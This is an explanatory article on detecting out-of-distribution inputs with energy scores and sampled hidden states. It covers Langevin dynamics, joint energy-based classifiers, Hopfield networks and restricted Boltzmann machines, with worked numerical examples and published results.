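# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by sampling a neural network's hidden layers

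## Energies, hidden-layer samples and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. A neural network computes its output through hidden layers, the vectors of numbers between input and output. An ordinary network produces exactly one set of these vectors for each input. If noise is added to the hidden layers, or if they are updated repeatedly until the network's state stops changing, one input produces many hidden states, or a path through them. Several families of detector use these states and paths as evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

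A digit classifier can be confident even when its input is not a digit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 0.51% of the test digits. They then gave it handwritten letters from EMNIST, which Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, had prepared in the same image format as MNIST so that any MNIST classifier could process them. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and a final softmax step turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%, so it has to classify a letter as a digit. The top digit's probability averaged 82.1% for letters, compared with 99.1% for real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural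 Networks*, tested another digit classifier and found that this average was 92% for printed letters and 91% for random noise.

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the top probability as close to 1 as one likes. Far from the data, such a network acts as a single linear function as the input is scaled up, so the gaps between its outputs grow with the factor, and softmax exponentiates them. With the MNIST network, scaling random noise images by a median factor of 1.5 was enough for 99.9% confidence, although the scaled images usually fell outside the valid range of pixel values.

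### Changes of class and changes of appearance

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution input is drawn from the same one. The definition depends on the input's source, so a badly malformed 7 from MNIST is rare but still in-distribution for a network trained on MNIST. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates OOD detection from outlier detection, since an outlier may come from a low-density part of the training distribution.

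The classes or their appearance can change between training and use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, model the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, as when drawings of dogs replace photographs of dogs. In a semantic shift, new classes appear and none of the model's labels is correct for them, as when a driving system with no bicycle category encounters a bicycle. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes.

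Researchers disagree about which of these a detector should flag. Yang and colleagues treat detecting new classes as the main task. *COOkeD* (2025) counts a known class with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle it. The choice affects results a good deal. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), many detectors meant for new classes respond mostly to appearance, and their performance drops when the in-distribution test data include known classes with a changed appearance.

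Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data clearly differ from it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separates the two by distance from the training set. *COOkeD* separates them by type of shift, with near-OOD sets differing only in class and far-OOD sets also differing in appearance. For a digit classifier, letters are near-OOD and pictures of clothing are far-OOD. The average top probability from Hein and colleagues' network was lower for clothing (0.654) than for letters (0.821).

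Near-OOD inputs are especially hard for detectors that use hidden layers, because a network is trained only to separate the classes in its training data. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs overlapped heavily with the cats in the network's last hidden layer. A standard detector based on distance in that layer scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

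Many detectors base their scores on measures of uncertainty, which can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves. A handwritten digit that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the model has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and, according to *JUCAL* (2026), should shrink as data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier that has trouble with cats because it was trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. More photographs of cats would fix the problem.

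Epistemic uncertainty seems the right kind to use for OOD detection, because an ambiguous digit is still a normal input. Mixing the two kinds measurably hurts detection. Li and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, for which several labels were correct. These photographs are in-distribution but uncertain, and detectors based on output uncertainty separated them from new classes only slightly better than chance, scoring around 0.6 on the same scale.

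### From an energy to samples

An energy is a number that a model assigns to a state or input, lower where the model finds it more probable. Hold the input x fixed and let h stand for the values of all the hidden units. The energy E(h; x) then defines a probability distribution over hidden states:

p(h | x) = exp(−E(h; x) / T) / Z(x)

The temperature T controls how tightly the distribution concentrates on low energies. Z(x) is the integral of the numerator over all h, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

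Scellier and Bengio (2017) study networks of this type in *Equilibrium Propagation*. They clamp the input units and let the other units move down the gradient of the energy. This process, called settling, ends at a fixed point, where the gradient is zero. During settling, the energy falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the state. They wanted a biologically plausible way to train networks, but a detector can use the same dynamics.

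Adding noise turns settling into sampling. A step of Langevin dynamics moves the state a little way down the gradient and then adds a random displacement:

h_new = h − η ∇E(h; x) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here η is the step size, ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to h, and ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient step moves the state towards lower energy, and the noise spreads it out. The factor √(2ηT) scales the noise so that the two balance at temperature T. Scellier and Bengio give the continuous-time version with noise strength σ, which corresponds to T = σ²/2. Over a time η, that noise has variance σ²η = 2ηT, which is the square of the factor in the update.

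With small steps, the chain of states approaches its stationary distribution p(h | x), which a further step leaves unchanged. The starting state is arbitrary, and the early states still depend on it, so they are usually discarded as burn-in. There is no general rule for how long the burn-in should be, and Scellier and Bengio say only that the dynamics must run "for long enough". If the energy has a single valley, the influence of the starting state may fade quickly. If it has two valleys separated by a high ridge, a chain can stay in the first for a very long time, and its samples will look stable even though they miss the part of the distribution around the second.

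A detector can measure three things in these dynamics. The first is the energy, either at the fixed point or averaged over samples. The second is the sample spread, which is how far apart the hidden states or outputs lie over repeated noisy runs on one input. The third is how the state settles, measured by the number of steps it takes, the distance it travels, or the route it follows. These measures can give conflicting results, even in a model with one hidden unit.

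### One hidden unit, worked through

Let the hidden unit z follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). Given z, let the input x follow N(2z, 1). Leaving out constants, the energy is the sum of two squared errors:

E(z; x) = z²/2 + (x − 2z)²/2

The first term penalises unusual values of z, and the second penalises a mismatch between z and the input. (This is also the smallest possible predictive coding network, a design in which each layer predicts the one below.) Rearranging gives

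E(z; x) = (5/2)(z − 0.4x)² + x²/10

At T = 1, z given x therefore has mean 0.4x and variance 0.2 for every x. The minimum energy is x²/10, which is 0.1 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 10. Inputs from this model have variance 2² + 1 = 5, so x = 10 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean and a detector should flag it. The high energy at x = 10 is a strong sign that the input is unusual, but the spread of the z samples can't help detect it because it is the same for every x.

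This is because x²/10 does not contain z, so it cancels between the numerator of p(z | x) and Z(x). Samples of z cannot recover it, no matter how many we draw or how carefully.

The energy has its own weakness, because its level is informative only if the model determines the part of the energy that depends on x alone. Someone interested only in z could drop the term x²/2 from the original formula, since it too cancels. The samples would be the same, but the minimum energy would become −0.4x², which is −0.4 at x = 1 and −40 at x = 10, so the strange input would have the lower energy. A model of the inputs themselves determines this x-only part, but a model trained only to infer z from x may not.

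Spread measures curvature. Near a minimum, the variance is roughly T divided by the curvature of the energy, which is 5 in this example for every x. In a nonlinear network the curvature can change with the input, so spread may carry information about whether the input is OOD. The mathematics doesn't determine whether an OOD input would widen the spread or narrow it.

The same example shows what burn-in does. With η = 0.02, the Langevin update becomes z_new = 0.9z + 0.04x + 0.2ξ. The table shows many chains that all start at z = 0.

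| Steps | Mean of z at x = 10 | Variance of z at any x | Mean energy at x = 1 | Mean energy at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 24.3 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 0.207 | 0.62 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 3.98 | 0.211 | 0.63 | 10.5 |
| Exact distribution | 4 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 10.5 |

After five steps the mean energy at x = 10 is still more than twice its final value. The variance ends at 0.211 instead of 0.2 because the steps have a finite size. Smaller steps reduce this error but lengthen the burn-in.

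A short chain can also create a spread signal that does not exist. Suppose a detector pools the first 20 states of a single chain and computes their variance. The drift from 0 towards 4 contributes 0.86 to that variance at x = 10, and the drift from 0 towards 0.4 contributes 0.009 at x = 1. The detector would flag the right input, but it would be measuring distance travelled, and the signal would disappear after a proper burn-in. (A spread estimated from few samples has a random error as well.)

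Without noise, each settling step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to rest whatever the input, so the settling rate, like the spread, doesn't distinguish between inputs. The number of steps does, because the starting distance is 0.4 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 10. To come within 0.02 of rest, the state needs 29 steps in the first case and 51 in the second. This difference depends on the starting point, and would disappear in a network that starts from a good first guess of z, as some do to save time.

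### Sampling hidden states and sampling weights

The usual Bayesian route to epistemic uncertainty samples the network's weights. Training data leave many settings of the weights plausible, and a Bayesian method puts a probability distribution over them. It draws several settings, runs each on the same input and compares the predictions. Li and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the labels:

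H(average prediction) = average H of the single predictions + I(Y; Θ)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and I(Y; Θ), the mutual information between the label Y and the weights Θ, is the epistemic part. For example, if one of two equally plausible settings of the weights predicts a 4 with certainty and the other predicts a 9 with certainty, their average prediction is fifty-fifty, with entropy 0.69. Each prediction alone has entropy zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If both settings instead predict fifty-fifty, all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

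These definitions are still disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the common division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic contains contradictions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes cases like the two models that are certain but disagree. Their epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured as disagreement. It is close to zero under a rival set of axioms, where uncertainty falls as the number of plausible models falls, because only two remain.

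Sampling hidden states keeps the weights fixed, so it measures a different kind of uncertainty than sampling weights does. In the worked example, the variance of 0.2 is the uncertainty about z given x when the weights are known exactly, and it would remain after infinite training data. If the weight, 2 in the example, is itself uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resting value of z also varies across sampled weights. The standard deviation of that value is about 0.012 at x = 1 and 0.12 at x = 10, so sampling the weight detects the unusual input that sampling z missed.

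But this signal fades as data accumulate. A hundred times more data would typically cut the weight's standard deviation to 0.01 and the signal to a tenth of its size. Li and colleagues object more generally that with unlimited in-distribution data, the uncertainty about the weights vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse, approaching that of a network with a single fixed set of weights.

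The type of noise also matters. Langevin dynamics uses additive noise, whose size does not depend on the activation, while multiplicative noise rescales the activation. Dropout, which switches units off at random, is multiplicative. It can be seen as noise on either the states or the weights, because switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses the hidden vectors produced by dropout to detect OOD inputs.

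### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Every detector gives each input one score and compares it with a threshold. If a high score means "probably OOD", as with energy, the detector accepts inputs that score below the threshold and rejects the rest. The following made-up scores are for 20 in-distribution and 10 OOD inputs.

| Energy score | In-distribution inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 |
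| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 6 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves, so computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here, 10 OOD inputs and 20 in-distribution inputs form 200 pairs. The OOD input at 1.0 scores above 12 in-distribution inputs, the one at 2.0 above 17, the two at 3.0 above 19 each, and the six at 6.0 above all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 187 of the 200 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.935. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

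FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95%", where "in-distribution" is the positive answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same convention. Here, 95% is 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, so the threshold lies between 2.5 and 3.0. Two of the ten OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 0.20.

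The same change can affect AUROC and FPR95 quite differently. If one in-distribution input moves from 2.5 to 3.5, AUROC falls from 0.935 to 0.925, but FPR95 doubles to 0.40. FPR95 doubles because the threshold must rise above 3.5 to keep 19 in-distribution inputs, which also lets in the two OOD inputs at 3.0.

Hein and colleagues scored inputs to their digit network by its top probability, with low values indicating OOD. For clothing, AUROC was 0.972 and FPR95 was 0.121. For letters, AUROC was 0.883 and FPR95 was 0.374, so a threshold that kept 95% of the digits also let through more than a third of the letters. For noise images, AUROC was 0.998, but it dropped to 0.031, well below chance, when the researchers altered those images within a fixed limit per pixel to raise the network's confidence. An input altered in this way to change the output of a model or detector is called an adversarial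 input.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out for AUROC. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the threshold from the table would produce, on average, about 50 false alarms and 0.8 correct alarms per thousand inputs.

A more basic difficulty is that the best possible model of the training data may not give the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with in-distribution data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1). The correct energy for the training data, x²/2, gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A score that simply increases with x reaches 0.921, even though it treats −3 as more normal than 0. Detection depends on how much likelier x is under the OOD source than under the training source, and the training data provide information about only the second of these likelihoods. The energy x²/10 from the worked example has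 the same limitation, since it would assign the lowest possible energy to readings from a faulty sensor that always returned exactly zero.

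## The energy of a classifier's outputs

A detector that samples hidden states has to run at least part of the network many times for each input. An energy score can be computed from the outputs of a single run of an ordinary classifier, with almost no extra computation. A sampling detector has to outperform this score to justify the additional computation.

### Deriving the score

A classifier with K classes computes K outputs f_1(x), ..., f_K(x), known as logits. The formula that links energies to probabilities over hidden states also works for labels. If the pair (x, y) has energy −f_y(x), the distribution over labels is

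p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is exactly softmax. To get one energy for the input alone, we require exp(−E(x)/T) to equal Z(x), the total over all labels. Taking logarithms gives

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

Physicists call this energy a free energy. At T = 1, it is below the negative of the largest logit by at most log K, so it depends mostly on that logit.

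| Outputs | Top softmax probability | Energy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | −10.0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | −2.55 |
| (15, 5, 5) | 0.9999 | −15.0 |
| (7, 6, 6) | 0.576 | −7.55 |

The last two rows add 5 to every output of the first two. The energy falls by 5, but the probabilities stay the same, because the factor exp(5) appears in both the numerator and Z(x). In the worked example with one hidden unit, the term x²/10 cancelled in the same way. Here E(x) cancels, so no score computed from the softmax probabilities can recover it.

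Ordinary classifier training has the same blind spot. Its loss depends only on the probabilities, so it leaves the level of the energy open.

### Training a classifier as a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this freedom to make a classifier model its inputs as well. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, interprets the logits as

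p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is now a single constant for all inputs and labels. Summing over the labels gives p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with the energy defined above at T = 1. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives softmax again, so the classifier works as before. But adding 5 to every logit of one input now has a meaning: it makes that input about 148 times as probable.

Training maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second contains Z, an integral over all possible images that nobody can compute, but the term's gradient has a simple form. Following it lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. Those samples come from running Langevin dynamics on the pixels with the weights fixed. Sampling chains tend to end up in any low-energy region far from the data, and training then raises that region's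 energy.

The chains are short because each step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every chain from fresh noise, they needed at least 80 steps to train stably, and even then the models eventually diverged. They therefore kept 10,000 earlier samples in a replay buffer, started most chains from these, and ran only 20 steps per update.

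Grathwohl and colleagues also reduced the noise. With their step size of η = 1, Langevin dynamics at T = 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, but they used 0.01. That corresponds to a temperature of 0.00005, so their chains were close to plain gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. They also noticed that young chains almost always showed frogs and old chains almost always showed cars. If the chains had reached a stationary distribution, the images would not depend on a chain's age.

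JEM, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 92.9% of the test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. The OOD test inputs were house numbers (SVHN), photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) and faces (CelebA). The table gives AUROC. Glow is a normalizing flow, a type of model that computes exact densities through invertible steps.

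| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| JEM, top probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, density p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient of log p(x) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Glow, density p(x) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

JEM's density detected OOD inputs much better than Glow's, but worse than JEM's own softmax confidence on all three sets. The gradient-based score is the length of the gradient, which is the speed at which the image would start to settle if there were no noise. A long gradient is treated as a sign that the input is OOD. This score beat the density on every set.

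### Energy without the sampling

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) skipped the density training and computed E(x) from an ordinary classifier. On a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 51.04% with softmax confidence to 33.01% with energy. Energy did better because it can separate images that get nearly the same softmax confidence. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

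Liu and colleagues explain the difference with an identity that holds at T = 1:

log(top probability) = E(x) + largest logit

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal.

Average AUROC improved less, from 0.909 to 0.919. For images of textures, AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852, although FPR95 improved. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, energy lowered average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%, but a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better, at 54.04%. It measures how far an input's hidden activations lie from the average activations of each class, allowing for their normal variation.

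Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to widen the energy gap, using a large set of unlabelled outlier images. They added this term to the classification loss, with weight 0.1:

average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first average is over training images and the second over outliers. With margins m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, for example, a training image at energy −20 contributes 9 and an outlier at −7 contributes 4. Images already on the right side of their margin contribute nothing. (The paper's list of candidate margins has the two labels swapped.)

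Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the softmax probabilities to be uniform on the same outliers. Classification error hardly changed. These results are not comparable with those of a detector trained only on in-distribution data, because the outliers supply information about OOD inputs. Whether the gap is as large for other kinds of OOD input depends on the outliers chosen.

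### Where energy scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Both papers are now mostly of historical interest, but other work still uses their methods. Energy has become a standard baseline and a component of newer scores. *TriScore* (2026), for instance, combines it with two other signals.

Short chains are still the normal way to train energy models of images. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) used 40 Langevin steps per update on compressed versions of ImageNet images, and they call their sampler "efficient but biased". Generated images were best overall at 60 steps, and longer chains made them more typical of their class but less varied. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), successors of JEM have either kept the sampling loop or replaced it with a trained generator. The instability also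 remains, and *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) gives it as the reason to look for other samplers.

How plain energy ranks against other detection scores depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares energy, softmax confidence and the largest logit on three networks, and each score had the lowest FPR95 on a different one. On ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 50.46% and AUROC of 0.840 for energy, with the worst results on near-OOD images.

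Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They used four training datasets and several training methods, with five random seeds for each combination of network and method. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate image-and-text model. They looked for groups of top scores with no statistically significant differences between them, rather than a single best score.

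On the convolutional network, energy was often in the top group for near and mid shifts, but scores based on the geometry of the last hidden layer did better for far shifts. On the vision transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly a low-dimensional reconstruction fit the hidden activations, and energy was not among the top performers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this to how tightly each class's activations cluster and how well they line up with the classifier's weights. They trained a predictor on such measurements from VGG-13 and used it to shortlist scores for another convolutional network, ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest fixed choice did. That figure overstates the practical benefit, since a shortlist held about eight of the 22 scores and someone would still have to choose among them.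 Random shortlists of the same size did worse, though, so the measurements do help identify good scores. The method transferred only partially to other families of network.

The best detector can also depend on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, and no detector was best for all of them. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark whose OOD images come from ImageNet's validation set, a Mahalanobis-type score was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network. But the lowest FPR95 for any pairing of detector and network was 64.4%.

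Training an energy model on the inputs can still give strong results on easy data. In *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, Zemouri (2026) trained an energy model and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, together on MNIST digits. Each sampling cycle ran ten Langevin steps, passed the image through the autoencoder, and ran ten more steps. In the three best cases from 13 training runs, AUROC ranged from 0.968 to 0.984 and FPR95 from 15.75% down to 1.21%. These are the best values seen at any point in training, so they are optimistic, and MNIST is a small test.

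Within a single run, the best detector and the best image generator were often different checkpoints. Checkpoints with the largest energy gap between training images and generated ones often produced poor images with little variety. Zemouri also suggests that lower energies in the replay buffer are associated with better detection, but the run with the lowest energy had the second-worst AUROC of the nine listed.

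### Does the energy have to be a density?

The main objection to the output energy is that ordinary training does not make it reflect the density of the inputs. We could add any function c(x) to all the logits without changing the training loss, and the energy would shift by −c(x). In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues argued that energy is "linearly aligned" with log p(x). That is true of the density the energy defines, but this density may be very different from that of the training data.

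Their revised version argues from the training loss instead. A training step lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energies of the others, which they expect to lower E(x) overall on in-distribution data. E(x) does fall for many inputs, but not all. For example, suppose the outputs are (2, 1, 1) and training can change them freely. A small step lowers E(x) if the first label is correct, but raises it if the second label is correct. The argument also doesn't establish how training changes E(x) for inputs that never appear in the training data.

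In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier OOD images whose pixel values they had not scaled to the usual range. Using energy as the score gave an average precision of 30.69%, against 100% for a normalizing flow. In a test with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and OOD images, 30.69% is the lowest possible value and means every OOD image had a lower energy than every CIFAR-10 image. The largest logit probably keeps growing far from the data, as the result by Hein and colleagues on scaled inputs suggests, and this lowers the energy.

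Training the energy as a density does not consistently make it better at detecting OOD inputs than other density estimators. Elflein and colleagues trained energy models in three ways and compared them with normalizing flows on images and tables of measurements. The energy models' average precision was 11.9% better than the flows' when trained with Langevin samples, 4.3% better with a trained generator, and 4.3% worse with score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density. Elflein's 2021 master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, likewise found that energy models had no inherent advantage over other density estimators on most datasets. Adding labels during training improved detection of natural OOD data by about 30% on average, but made detection of noise and other artificial inputs about 12% worse.

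Defenders of the energy score can reply that a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and that having a proper density doesn't guarantee this. Glow, which has a proper density, scored only 0.05 on house numbers. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's energy reached 0.91 on the same test, while JEM's density reached 0.67. This is a good defence of energy as a practical score, but it gives up the theoretical reason to trust it on a new kind of input. Li and colleagues reject both approaches, arguing that scores from supervised classifiers measure the wrong thing and that density models have fundamental limits too.

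A compromise is to model the density of a classifier's hidden activations instead of the pixels. Elflein and colleagues did this and raised average precision by about 54% on natural OOD images and 11% on artificial ones, compared with energy models trained directly on the images. The activations came from a single deterministic run, so a detector that samples hidden states should have to beat both this kind of score and the output energy.

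## Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines assign an energy to the states of their units, and they settle or sample as part of their normal operation. A Hopfield network lowers its energy until it stops changing. A Boltzmann machine adds noise to this descent, and in its simplest form we can compute the energy and the spread of its samples exactly.

### Settling into stored patterns

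Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that works as a memory. Given a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it recovers the original. It has N units, each with a state s_i of +1 or −1, and a connection of strength J_ij between every two units. In the notation of *External Stimuli on Neural Networks*, the energy and the connections are

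E(s) = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j, with J_ij = (1/N) Σ_p ξ_i^p ξ_j^p

The first sum runs over all pairs of units and the second over the stored patterns ξ^p. Two units with the same sign in most patterns get a positive connection, so the energy is lower when they agree.

The network settles by repeatedly picking a unit, adding up J_ij s_j over the other units, and giving the unit the sign of the total. Every change of sign lowers the energy, so the network eventually reaches a state where no single change would lower it further. This state is an attractor because nearby states move towards it.

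Suppose a network of 100 units stores a single pattern, which has an energy of −49.5. A copy with 10 wrong signs starts at −31.5, and an input with 45 wrong signs, which is little better than random, starts at 0. Both settle into the stored pattern and end at −49.5. The final energy is therefore useless for detection, but the two inputs differ in their starting energy and in the number of units that change sign (10 against 45).

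Some attractors are spurious, meaning that nobody stored them. An input with 55 wrong signs settles into the stored pattern with every sign reversed. The lecture notes *Notes and Graphics Associative Memory* describe this effect. The reversed pattern has the same energy as the stored one, −49.5, so a detector would accept it as equally familiar. Networks that store several patterns can also settle into mixtures of them.

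Storage is limited too. According to *Attractor Metabolic Networks*, a network of N units can recall about 0.138N patterns, or 14 for 100 units. A detector only needs to tell familiar patterns from new ones, which is easier, and the number of patterns for which a network can do this grows with N².

### Adding noise

A Boltzmann machine usually has units that are 0 or 1. The drive x of a unit is the amount by which the energy falls when the unit switches on. A Hopfield network would switch the unit on whenever x is positive, while a Boltzmann machine does so with probability

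σ(x/T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/T))

The two rules agree near T = 0. At higher temperatures, the machine sometimes moves to a higher-energy state, and after enough updates its states follow the stationary distribution. This method of resampling each unit given the current values of the others is called Gibbs sampling. Unlike Langevin dynamics, it needs no gradient and has no step-size error, but it can also stay stuck near one energy minimum for a long time.

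The restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, avoids this problem when the input is fixed. It has visible units v for the input and hidden units h, with connections only between the two layers:

E(v, h) = −Σ a_i v_i − Σ b_j h_j − Σ v_i W_ij h_j

Here a_i and b_j are biases, and W_ij are the connection weights. Hidden unit j has the drive x_j = b_j + Σ_i v_i W_ij, which does not depend on the other hidden units. A Gibbs step can therefore draw the whole hidden layer at once, and a second step can draw the visible layer from it in the same way. With the input fixed, the first draw of h is an exact sample, so a detector needs no burn-in. Long chains matter mainly in training, when the model has to generate its own inputs.

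The independence of the hidden units also makes it possible to sum over all their states. The free energy of an input is F(v) = −log Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) at T = 1. With H hidden units the sum has 2^H terms, but it factorises, and each unit contributes a factor of 1 for being off plus exp(x_j) for being on. This gives

F(v) = −Σ a_i v_i − Σ_j log(1 + exp(x_j))

*Investigating Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines in Regime Detection* (Rentala, 2025) derives this formula and a version for continuous inputs, in which Σ (v_i − a_i)²/(2σ_i²) replaces the first term. In both versions the model's density is exp(−F(v)) divided by a constant, so inputs with lower F always have higher density. The energy of a classifier's outputs has the same log-sum-exp form, but ordinary classifier training doesn't make it correspond to a density.

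### Strange inputs can make samples agree

A hidden unit that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p) over repeated samples. With a drive of 0, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible. With a drive of 4, p is 0.982 and the variance is about 0.018, so the unit is close to saturation and gives the same value in nearly every sample.

An RBM with one continuous input v, one hidden unit, a weight of 2, biases of 0 and σ = 1 has free energy v²/2 − log(1 + exp(2v)). Inputs sampled from this model form two overlapping clusters, with about 12% following N(0, 1) and 88% following N(2, 1).

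| Input v | Drive | Variance of the hidden unit | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | −1.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | −2.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 30.0 |

The input 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer cluster, and the free energy clearly identifies it as out-of-distribution. But its hidden samples almost never differ, while those of the ordinary input 0 differ as much as possible. A detector that flagged high spread would flag 0 and miss 10, because spread here reflects only uncertainty about which cluster an input belongs to.

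The free energy detects the strange input because of its quadratic term, which is 50 at v = 10. The hidden term is −20, so on its own it would make the input look more normal. Rentala observed both effects in financial data. He trained a continuous RBM, with biases that depended on the previous five days, on 19 market indicators from 2013 to 2019 and ran it on data from 2020 onwards. During the crash of early 2020, the quadratic term rose sharply, the hidden term dropped sharply, and the total free energy spiked.

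Rentala interprets the drop as the model recognising a "crisis regime". The one-unit example suggests a simpler explanation, since any large input in the direction of the weights would produce the same drop. He also trained a binary version, which has no quadratic term. Its free energy was mostly noise and did not clearly rise during the crash. He attributes this to the 16-bit coding of the inputs, in which a small change in value can flip many bits. He presents these results as plots over time and does not report a detection score.

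### Tests on tables and video

Hidden units do not always saturate. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Niimi (2026) measured their entropy, which, like variance, is highest at p = 0.5. He used records of 45,211 bank customers, treating the 11.7% who took up an offer as anomalies. He also used records of 74,826 network connections, of which 10% were attacks. He trained each model only on normal rows, with 20 random seeds.

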